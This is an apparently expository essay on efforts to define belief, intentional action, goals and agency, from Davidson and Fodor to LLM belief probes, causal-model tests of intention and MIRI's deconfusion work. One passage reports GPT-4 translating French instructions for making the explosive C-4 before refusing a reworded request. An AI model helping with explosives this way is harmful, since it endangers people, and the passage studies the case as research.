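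In "Mental Events" (1970), the American philosopher Donald Davidson explained why belief might be impossible to define in physical terms. If Maria takes an umbrella, we can infer that she expects rain only if we also assume that she wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas help. We have to attribute many beliefs and desires at once, and we choose the ones that make her reasonably consistent and mostly right. Descriptions of her neurons don't have to make her rational in this way. Davidson concluded that no strict law could connect a type of brain state with a type of belief.

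Davidson thought that mental events cause physical ones, that every cause and effect must fall under some strict law, and that all strict laws are physical. He concluded that each mental event is also a physical event, so minds are not separate from the physical world. Geologists don't have strict laws about volcanoes either, but they can still say what a volcano is. Davidson's argument counts against an exact physical definition of belief, but it leaves room for an approximate one that is good enough for science.

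### The problem of error

From the late 1970s, several philosophers tried to explain in physical terms what makes a mental state represent one thing and not another. They began with natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire because fire causes it. Suppose a pattern of brain activity, which we can call "horse", occurs when someone thinks of horses. The simplest theory is that this pattern means horse because horses cause it.

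But on a dark night, a cow might also cause a person to think "horse". We want to say that the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. The theory could equally imply that "horse" means "horse or cow on a dark night", in which case the person has made no mistake. In 1984 the American philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Natural signs, such as smoke from a fire, don't help because they can't misrepresent anything. A solution must also avoid concepts like "means" and "intends", since these are what the theory is supposed to explain.

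Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) based meaning on information. A signal carries the information that something is a horse only if, given the signal, the probability that it is a horse is 1. If meaning were only the information carried, error would be impossible, so Dretske proposed that a representation gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher ensures that only horses trigger "horse". If a cow triggers it later, the learner has made a mistake.

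Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning stops. He also argued that a cow seen on a dark night just before the end of training would have triggered "horse", so the training fits "horse or cow on a dark night" just as well. We could reply that the teacher meant the learner to recognize horses, but this relies on an intention. In 1988 Dretske gave function a larger role. On his account, learning lets a state control behaviour because of what it indicates, and this gives the state the function of indicating that thing. But whenever "horse" indicated a horse during training, it also indicated a horse or a cow on a dark night, so the same problem arises.

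Ruth Millikan explained mental content through natural selection in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped its owner's ancestors survive, and it keeps that function even when it fails. On her account, if responding to a signal helped an animal's ancestors only when a certain thing was present, the signal represents that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this approach with rabbits that freeze when certain neurons fire. If freezing helped because dogs were nearby, the firing means "dog", and a firing triggered by a fox on a dark night is an error. Similarly, "horse" means horse if the mechanism behind it helped our ancestors by responding to horses.

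Fodor replied that rabbits would survive just as well if their neurons responded to anything that looked like a dog, so it was unclear why the firing should mean "dog" and not "thing that looks like a dog". Millikan and Karen Neander answered that avoiding dogs explains the rabbits' success, because dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. But Nicholas Agar pointed out that what matters to a rabbit is whether the animal is a predator, so by the same reasoning it seems the firing should mean something like "predator" instead of "dog".

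Davidson gave another well-known counterexample in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of him. The copy behaves just as he did, but it has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's account it has no thoughts. She accepted this consequence.

Fodor published his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and later revised it. Cows on dark nights trigger "horse" only because horses do. If horses no longer triggered it, those cows wouldn't either, but if the person learned to recognize cows in the dark, horses would still trigger it. In the later version, "horse" means horse if:

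1. it is a law that horses cause "horse";
2. anything else that causes "horse" does so only because horses do, and the reverse is not true; and
3. this dependence holds now, not merely in the past.

The third condition deals with a case from Pavlov's experiments. A trained dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean food.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that a well-placed electrode could trigger "horse" whether or not horses did, which breaks the second condition. An electrode could do the same with almost any pattern of brain activity. Fodor presented his conditions as sufficient for meaning, not necessary, so he could say that "horse" gets its meaning in some other way. But if brains almost never meet the conditions, the theory explains very little. The theory may also be circular. Cows are supposed to trigger "horse" only because horses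 do. The obvious explanation is that people mistake cows for horses, but this assumes that "horse" already means horse.

In 1999 Robert Rupert suggested a simpler rule for natural kinds, such as animal species. A symbol means whichever kind triggers it most reliably. Suppose a child's symbol was triggered all three times she met a horse and four of the six times she met a cow. The symbol means horse, even though cows have triggered it more often. But a question like "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" might trigger a child's symbol for pigs more reliably than real pigs do.

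According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no approach is commonly agreed to solve the problem. In an online discussion, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan wrote that none of the informational or biological accounts picks out contents as precise as those people assume thoughts have. Some philosophers still defend and revise these theories, so the outcome is "stalled".

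### Beliefs and desires from choices

Decision theorists tried to infer people's beliefs and desires together from their preferences, without looking for either in the brain. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey described the method in 1926, and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed a full version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

Suppose Nora would rather win a holiday than a bicycle. She is equally happy with a gamble that gives her the holiday if a coin lands heads and the bicycle if it lands tails, or with the reverse. As long as she doesn't care about the coin itself, her degree of belief in heads must be 1/2. Let the holiday have a value of 100 and the bicycle 0. If she is indifferent between a camera and the coin gamble, the camera is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between a watch and an equal chance of the camera or the bicycle, the watch is worth 25.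 If she is also indifferent between the watch and a gamble that gives her the holiday if it rains tomorrow and the bicycle if it doesn't, her degree of belief in rain is 25/100, or 1/4.

A representation theorem generalizes this procedure. It assumes that someone's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions. One is that if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, she prefers *A* to *C*. The theorem shows that we can then assign a probability *P* to each possible state of the world *s* and a number *U*, called a utility, to each outcome, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher total

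Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(outcome of the gamble in *s*).

In Savage's version, the probabilities are unique. The utilities are also unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Economists and statisticians liked this result because it connected degrees of belief with observable choices. It also seemed to explain why rational people's degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability. According to *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, standard decision theory still starts with preferences and constructs probabilities and utilities from them.

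Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject this as a foundation, arguing that the theorems neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor show that rational people must have probabilistic beliefs and maximize expected utility. Easwaran (2014) likewise notes that the theorems do not show that the constructed probabilities match the person's degrees of belief.

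One reason for doubt is that different beliefs can produce the same choices. Suppose Nora is indifferent between winning a dollar if it rains and winning a dollar if it doesn't. She may think the chance of rain is 1/2 and value the dollar equally either way. Or she may think the chance is 1/4 and value a dollar three times as much on a rainy day, perhaps because she'll need the bus. Both explanations give the two bets equal expected utility. Savage ruled out the second by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world. This is often sensible, but it's an assumption about what she wants, which the theorem was supposed to let us infer from her choices.

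Real people also often break the theorem's conditions, and then it doesn't assign them any probabilities. In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek gave the example of an enlightened monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He has no preferences from which to derive probabilities, but he can still think that rain is likely.

A defender can reply that having a belief is just behaving in ways that the belief helps to predict, so there is no hidden fact that the theorem leaves out. This reply works fairly well for people who make many varied choices, but not for the monk. Economists and statisticians rely on the theorems to describe consistent choice, but the question of what belief and desire are remains open. The grade is therefore "adopted for a narrower use".

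### Beliefs in language models

Researchers have recently needed a test for belief in language models, partly because it's hard to say whether a model is lying without knowing what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that representation theorems would help. We can offer a model a bet, but we can't pay it, and it isn't clear that it has preferences. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and change everything inside the model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed four criteria for an internal state that represents a sentence as true or false:

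- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent, including when someone rephrases a sentence or combines it with others.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

All four are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein chose them partly because they would be useful to researchers. This makes their proposal very close to an explication in Carnap's sense.

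Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments showed why accuracy isn't enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true sentences from false ones. It was right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original data. This resembles the problem of the horse and the cow, because a state that seems to mean "true" might instead mean "true and easy to check online".

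The use criterion helps here because researchers can change the state and see what happens. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. This is harder to test for beliefs in general, because nobody fully understands how a model combines them with everything else it computes.

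*Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that, even in people, a state can represent the world without being a belief. Beliefs differ from other such states in the standard of correctness that applies to them. For example, a false belief is a mistake, but imagining something false is not.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, returned to inferring belief from behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then estimated a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict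 the others.

Smolin and Wilder had to restrict how this number could affect the answers. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so without restrictions it could encode any pattern of behaviour, and every system would count as having beliefs. For example, they required that a higher degree of belief always make a given decision more likely, or always less likely. Even with these restrictions, the estimates for the most capable models put about 80% to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

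This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful concept for predicting capable models, at least on yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence that the models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. A medical calculator that computed one risk score and used it to answer all 16 prompts would do at least as well, and few people would say it believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle what belief is. They also found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably while it reasons, so the belief may belong to a particular run and not to the model as a whole.

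The internal and behavioural criteria can disagree, and neither is standard. The outcome is therefore "stalled" by the tests in section 1, but this grade is less informative than the others because researchers have worked on the question for only a few years.

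## Intention, goals and agency, from 1963 to 2026

Beliefs and desires also explain what people do, and since 1963 philosophers have tried to use them to define intentional action. ("Intentional" here means "on purpose", not the technical sense from section 7.) That year Davidson argued that when people act for a reason, a desire and a belief cause the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but if he went for the haircut, only that desire explains it. On Davidson's account, this is because only the desire for a haircut caused him to go. This suggests defining an intentional action as one caused by the person's reasons for doing it.

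### Davidson's climber

In 1973 Davidson described a counterexample to his own account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. As in Gettier's cases, all the conditions hold, but an accident connects them.

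The obvious repair is to require that the reasons cause the action *in the right way*, but then we have to say what the right way is. One proposal is that the intention must directly cause the movement. This excludes the climber, because his anxiety comes between the thought and his hand slipping. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every ordinary action, so we need to know which intermediate steps are harmless.

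Another proposal is that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who let go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and might not open it at all if he noticed that a latch also held the rope to his belt. The frightened climber's hand would not adjust in these ways. This is probably the most promising repair, but reflexes can adjust to circumstances too, so a movement would still count as intentional if a wish caused it by setting off a flexible enough reflex.

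Davidson also described a man who shoots at someone and misses badly, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man meant to fire the gun, but he doesn't seem to have killed his victim intentionally. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser suggested in 1994 that an intentional result must follow the agent's plan, and this man's plan did not include a stampede. Yet few plans are very detailed, and a killing can seem intentional even when it departs from the plan, as when a bullet glances off a wall before it hits the victim.

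According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreed solution, and Davidson doubted that anyone could complete the definition. *On deviant causal chains* argues that no general criterion is needed. That may be enough for everyday life, where people can judge each case, but it leaves the most important words of the definition unexplained.

The main rival to causal theories comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe it. If we ask a man why he is pumping water and he sincerely answers that he didn't know he was, he isn't doing it intentionally. Davidson's counterexample was a man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may doubt that the tenth is coming through, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. Both approaches still have defenders, so the definition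 of intentional action is "stalled".

### Intention as commitment

People can also intend to do something long before they do it. In 1987 the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that such intentions are not just combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose someone finds Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive for a holiday. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, she stops deliberating, although she likes it no better than before. She can then book a hotel and make other plans around the trip, which would be pointless if she expected to keep changing her mind.

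In 1990 the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned part of this theory into logic. They wanted to provide specifications for artificial agents and also to approximate a theory of human action. Their central concept was a persistent goal. A person has a persistent goal that *p* if:

1. she believes that *p* is not true yet;
2. she has chosen that *p* will be true later, which means that it comes true in every future compatible with her choices; and
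3. she will not give up this choice before she believes either that *p* is true or that it never will be.

Under one definition, a person intends an action if she has the persistent goal of having done it right after believing she was about to do it. Someone who intends to ring a bell but rings it by accidentally bumping into it has not carried out her intention, because she didn't believe she was about to ring it. The definition seems to have more trouble with a climber who intends to let go but loses his grip by accident, because he feels it failing and so expects to let go.

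In 1992 Munindar Singh pointed out three faults, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, describe and try to repair:

- Some goals come true without anyone acting. Suppose Ruth has the persistent goal that her football team will win the league. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody keeps a goal forever, so she will eventually drop this one, and she can do so only when she believes that the team has won or never will. If she never thinks it impossible, and is always right when she thinks they have won, it follows that the team will win, even if she does nothing to help.
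- Nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Someone who has just rung a bell on purpose believes that she has just done so, and the first condition says that she can't have a persistent goal that she believes is already true.
- Nobody can carry out two intentions at once without knowing in advance how to fit all the steps together.

Creel and colleagues dealt with the first fault by assuming that nobody procrastinates forever, so anyone who keeps a goal eventually acts on it. This requirement is sensible for a robot but less convincing as a description of people. For the second fault, they tied each action to an expected result. For example, a lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. For the third, they added a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a complete plan.

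Foreseen side effects are also a problem. Tom wants a dentist to fill his tooth and expects it to hurt. The filling hurts in every future compatible with his choices, so by the definition he has chosen the pain too. Cohen and Levesque could answer that he isn't committed to the pain, because he would stop choosing it as soon as he heard about an anaesthetic. But if he never hears of one and goes ahead, he keeps choosing the pain until he has felt it, which meets all three conditions. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problem survives in both versions of the theory. Logical omniscience, which also affects Hintikka's logic of knowledge, survives in both too.

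Even so, the theory became the standard reference for belief-desire-intention logics, and it helped inspire an industrial robotics application and a system for coordinating teams of programs. Programs of this kind store beliefs, goals and current plans separately. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that these frameworks usually take intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning. The objection is serious for modern AI because programmers don't write intentions into a neural network, as they do in belief-desire-intention programs, so they don't know in advance where to find them.

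This work's grade is "adopted for a narrower use". Programmers relied more on the general approach than on Cohen and Levesque's exact formula, and the attempt to approximate a theory of human action is still unfinished.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an alternative to definition, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can often predict what a chess program will do by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, even if we have never seen its code. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. We could also say that a stone stays where it is because it wants to, but this would not improve our predictions.

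On this view, we don't need to find a particular structure inside the system or settle whether its goals are real in some deeper sense. But how useful it is to attribute goals seems to depend on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the movement of every particle in a person's body would not need to mention beliefs or goals. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss real patterns in the person's behaviour. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how strong a pattern must be, which several AI researchers have tried to specify exactly.

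### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

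(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose we swap the two probabilities and give the mouse time to learn this. If it starts choosing left, it is an agent under this definition.

The same kind of experiment can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice. This would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

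The definition correctly excludes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any designed plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that an earlier definition, based only on what a system actually does, could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

The results are stranger for machines. A thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. A program that learns by trial and error is generally not an agent once its training has ended and its behaviour is fixed, although the training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple systems often get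 their apparent goals from whatever made them. That is a fair point about thermostats, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a trained program, which may run for years after its training ends, is pursuing a goal.

### Intention in causal models

Other researchers have defined intention with the causal models from section 5. The basic idea in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) is that people intend an outcome of their action if they would not have acted if the action had not affected that outcome. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one man. She would have pulled the lever even if this had not affected whether the man died, so she did not intend his death.

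To make this exact, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with one or more alternatives. They fix certain outcomes at the values the action would have produced, and ask whether an alternative is now at least as good as the action. The agent intends to affect the smallest set of outcomes for which the answer is yes.

They answer Davidson's climber example by saying that he had no alternative when he let go, and that intending an action requires having an alternative. This gives the right result, but the formalism doesn't determine when anxiety leaves someone without a choice. Whoever builds the model has to decide that first, which was the hard part of the original problem.

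The results also depend on which variables the model includes. In another version of the trolley case, the side track loops back towards the five people, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulled the lever counts as intending the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, she counts as intending his death too.

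Or suppose a student studies for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the grades will get her a job that raises it by another 10. If we guarantee the grades, the job follows, and she no longer needs to study. If we guarantee only the job, she will still study for the grades. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can change this result by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, even though the student herself hasn't changed.

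Ward and colleagues used a similar idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. By this definition, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, so it correctly excludes the kind of side effect that troubled Cohen and Levesque.

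Ward and colleagues' definition also corrects a mistake in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which counts only the best possible outcome as intended. For example, an algorithm that recommends videos and scores points for viewing time scores most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends viewing only when the user is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, agents can intend only outcomes that they believe they can affect.

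Ward and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't require knowing what a system believes or wants. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour.

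The test gave a stranger result for the language model GPT-4. Ward and colleagues asked it to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But perhaps it didn't recognize what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or perhaps the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also gave the model new information. It's hard to see how to avoid this when we can inform a system only by writing to it.

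### Goal-directedness as predictability

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. Under its measure, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing that goal. The goal is a utility function, as in the representation theorems of section 7.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of skill at getting cheese. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its skill. They then choose the level that best predicts what the mouse does, which in this case means predicting that it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities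 that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for random guessing:

(0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and it is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect. When MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier by enlarging the target area in a simple simulated world, even perfect behaviour scored lower, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it.

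Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, though MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign would fix this. A more serious limit is that the score depends on which variables we measure. Without some restriction, any system whose behaviour involves no randomness would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, making the measure trivial, much like Ayer's criterion of meaning. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by looking only at selected effects on the world, not at the system's own actions. But if the researchers don't think of the system's real goal, the score may be misleadingly low.

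Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their cases, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so searching for cheese and wandering at random get the same score. This problem is mild because the score is 0, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal, so the mouse may still have one.

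Their question about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in the maze may fit all three. This resembles the problem of whether a thought means "horse" or "horse or cow on a dark night". The same difficulty arose in the simulation with the enlarged target. When MacDermott and colleagues used a program to search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high because the behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching the nearest part of the target.

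Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations become intractable when two mice compete, since each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Still, their conclusion goes too far. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but people can measure it objectively once they have chosen one. The same could be true of goal-directedness once people have chosen the variables, though there is no agreed way to choose them.

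### Several senses of "agency"

These researchers are not always trying to define the same thing. Kenton and colleagues listed seven earlier characterizations of agents, including Dennett's. Others defined an agent as a system that adjusts its behaviour to achieve an objective, or as a way for the future to influence the past through a model of the future. Many philosophers define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, while some biologists use the word for much simpler abilities that all organisms share.

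Engineers often use "agent" in yet another sense. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on using AI for research in cosmology, models an agent as a language model together with the information it receives and the tools it can use. By this definition, anyone can tell whether a product is an agent by looking at its parts, but being an agent in this sense doesn't imply that the product has goals of its own or that it would adapt if its actions had different effects.

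The philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin has made a similar complaint about "working memory" in cognitive science. Papers often use a rich concept in the introduction and then measure something much narrower in the experiments. Some alignment researchers think their own field does the same with "agency", using one sense in general arguments about the risks from AI and another in technical work. Gomez-Lavin proposes cataloguing the working definitions instead of insisting on a single one.

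This would prevent some bad arguments, but it wouldn't provide a concept that does everything alignment researchers want. *A hermeneutic net for agency* (tsvibt, 2023) argues that formal substitutes such as utility functions capture only some of what people mean by wanting something, but that researchers can't drop the idea, because they would still have to explain what determines the effects a powerful AI system aims for. The post recommends revising "agent", "goal", "belief" and many related concepts together, since clarifying any one of them relies on the others.

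The recent definitions of agency, intention and goal-directedness can be graded together because they use the same kind of causal model, and MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on three of the four. Even those three sometimes conflict. A trained program that reliably finds the cheese but can no longer learn gets the highest score for goal-directedness, but it generally isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. No definition is standard, so the outcome is "stalled", though the oldest of the four dates only from 2018.

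## The historical successes that alignment researchers cite, 2013 to 2022

Attempts to define agency and goals have stalled so far, but some researchers expect them to succeed because people eventually made other confusing concepts exact. Many of these researchers have worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Three texts by MIRI staff and one by the independent researcher John Wentworth cite 13 such concepts in total.

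### Deconfusion

MIRI calls its aim deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, defined this as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's example was infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the 1870s Georg Cantor proposed that two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. If we add eight apples to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the apples with the numbers 1 to 8, and each number *n* with *n* + 8, so the enlarged collection is the same size as before. Subtraction has no single answer, because removing infinitely many whole numbers may leave none, eight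 or infinitely many, depending on which ones we remove. The step to 8 = 0 therefore fails. Soares had learned such ideas by the age of 20, without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because people can teach one another to be less confused.

Soares argued that people often have mostly correct intuitions long before anyone makes them exact. Archimedes solved calculus problems nearly two thousand years before calculus existed. Michael Faraday discovered many facts about electricity and magnetism, but he could explain his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell studied Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations, which other physicists could build on. Soares thought that alignment research was still at Faraday's stage. He said that if pressed to explain what he meant by "optimization", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense.

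Deconfusion is a less demanding goal than explication, because a theory can make people less confused even if nobody uses it. MIRI's theory of logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares said that machine learning researchers weren't using it and weren't supposed to. He counted it as progress because, a few years earlier, nobody could write down any sensible method for doing this. This standard is reasonable for early research, but it makes success hard to check. People can think they understand a concept before anyone has defined it, as the members of the Vienna Circle did with verifiability. Soares acknowledged that the evidence for MIRI's progress was mostly abstract argument, with little to demonstrate in practice.

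### What the examples were meant to show

In 2013 Soares's predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, argued in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* that a problem can move from philosophy to mathematics and then to engineering. His main example was causation. Philosophers had wondered for centuries how people could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Pearl and others showed that we can sometimes infer causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software to do it. Muehlhauser also cited Solomonoff induction, although engineers had managed to use approximations of it only for very limited purposes.

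His third example was superrationality, cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea about the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Hofstadter argued that two players who know they reason alike will make the same choice, so they should cooperate.

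The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized a version of this idea for programs that can read each other's code. If each player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Participants in MIRI's workshops, including Patrick LaVictoire, found a less fragile rule, under which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. This lets programs cooperate even if their code differs.

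In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares (2015) recommended looking for problems that we couldn't solve even if they were much easier. For example, nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably make as much diamond as possible, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. This suggests that we lack some concepts, not just computing power.

Chess was once in the same position. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. It would then work backwards from the final positions, assuming that each player chooses the best move. No computer could finish this calculation, but the idea helped programmers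 write practical programs, one of which beat the world champion in the 1990s.

Soares also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before electronic computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on a firm foundation. He concluded that humans have "a pretty good track record" on such problems when they put in enough effort. In reply to a reader, he added that Pearl's graphical models had replaced a class of improvised methods in AI. The reader answered that the models had done so in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis.

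In 2018 Soares used history mainly to show how much a field gains when someone makes its ideas exact. Besides Cantor, Maxwell and Archimedes, he cited four other developments:

- Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton reformulated Newton's mechanics.
- Augustin-Louis Cauchy rebuilt calculus on a more careful definition of a limit.
- Mathematicians slowly accepted complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.
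- Logicians developed formal foundations for mathematics.

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) responds to the view that every definition is an imperfect substitute for what we mean. Imperfect substitutes often fail when someone tries hard to maximize them. The story goes that when planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made, it made tiny useless ones, and when they rewarded weight, it made huge ones. Wentworth wanted definitions that would still work under this pressure. He called them "True Names", and his example was mutual information.

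Suppose a device leaks a radio signal, and its designers want to be sure that nobody can learn anything from the leak. They might check that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device. But suppose the internal signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal *Y* is *X*². The correlation is zero, because *Y* is 1 whether *X* is high or low. Yet an eavesdropper who receives 0 knows that *X* is 0. Mutual information detects this:

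*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) × log₂ [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) × *P*(*y*))].

Here it equals about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if *X* and *Y* are independent, which means that knowing one never changes the probabilities for the other. In that case, no analysis of the leaked signal will reveal anything about *X*.

Wentworth's point is that such definitions are possible, and one good example is enough to show that. Maxwell's equations are also fair evidence of how useful an exact theory can be. But citing a track record makes a claim about how often people succeed, and the survivorship bias described in section 1 can affect that claim.

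### What kinds of concepts are on the list

The table classifies each concept by its subject and gives something that the exact version left out.

| Concept | Cited in | Kind | Something left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation (Pearl) | 2013 | Physical, in a broad sense | What makes one thing a cause of another |
| Prediction from evidence (Solomonoff) | 2013 | Mathematical | Which universal computer to use |
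| Superrationality (Hofstadter) | 2013 | Intentional | Players who can't read each other's code |
| Computation (Turing, Church) | 2015 | Mathematical | How much time a calculation needs |
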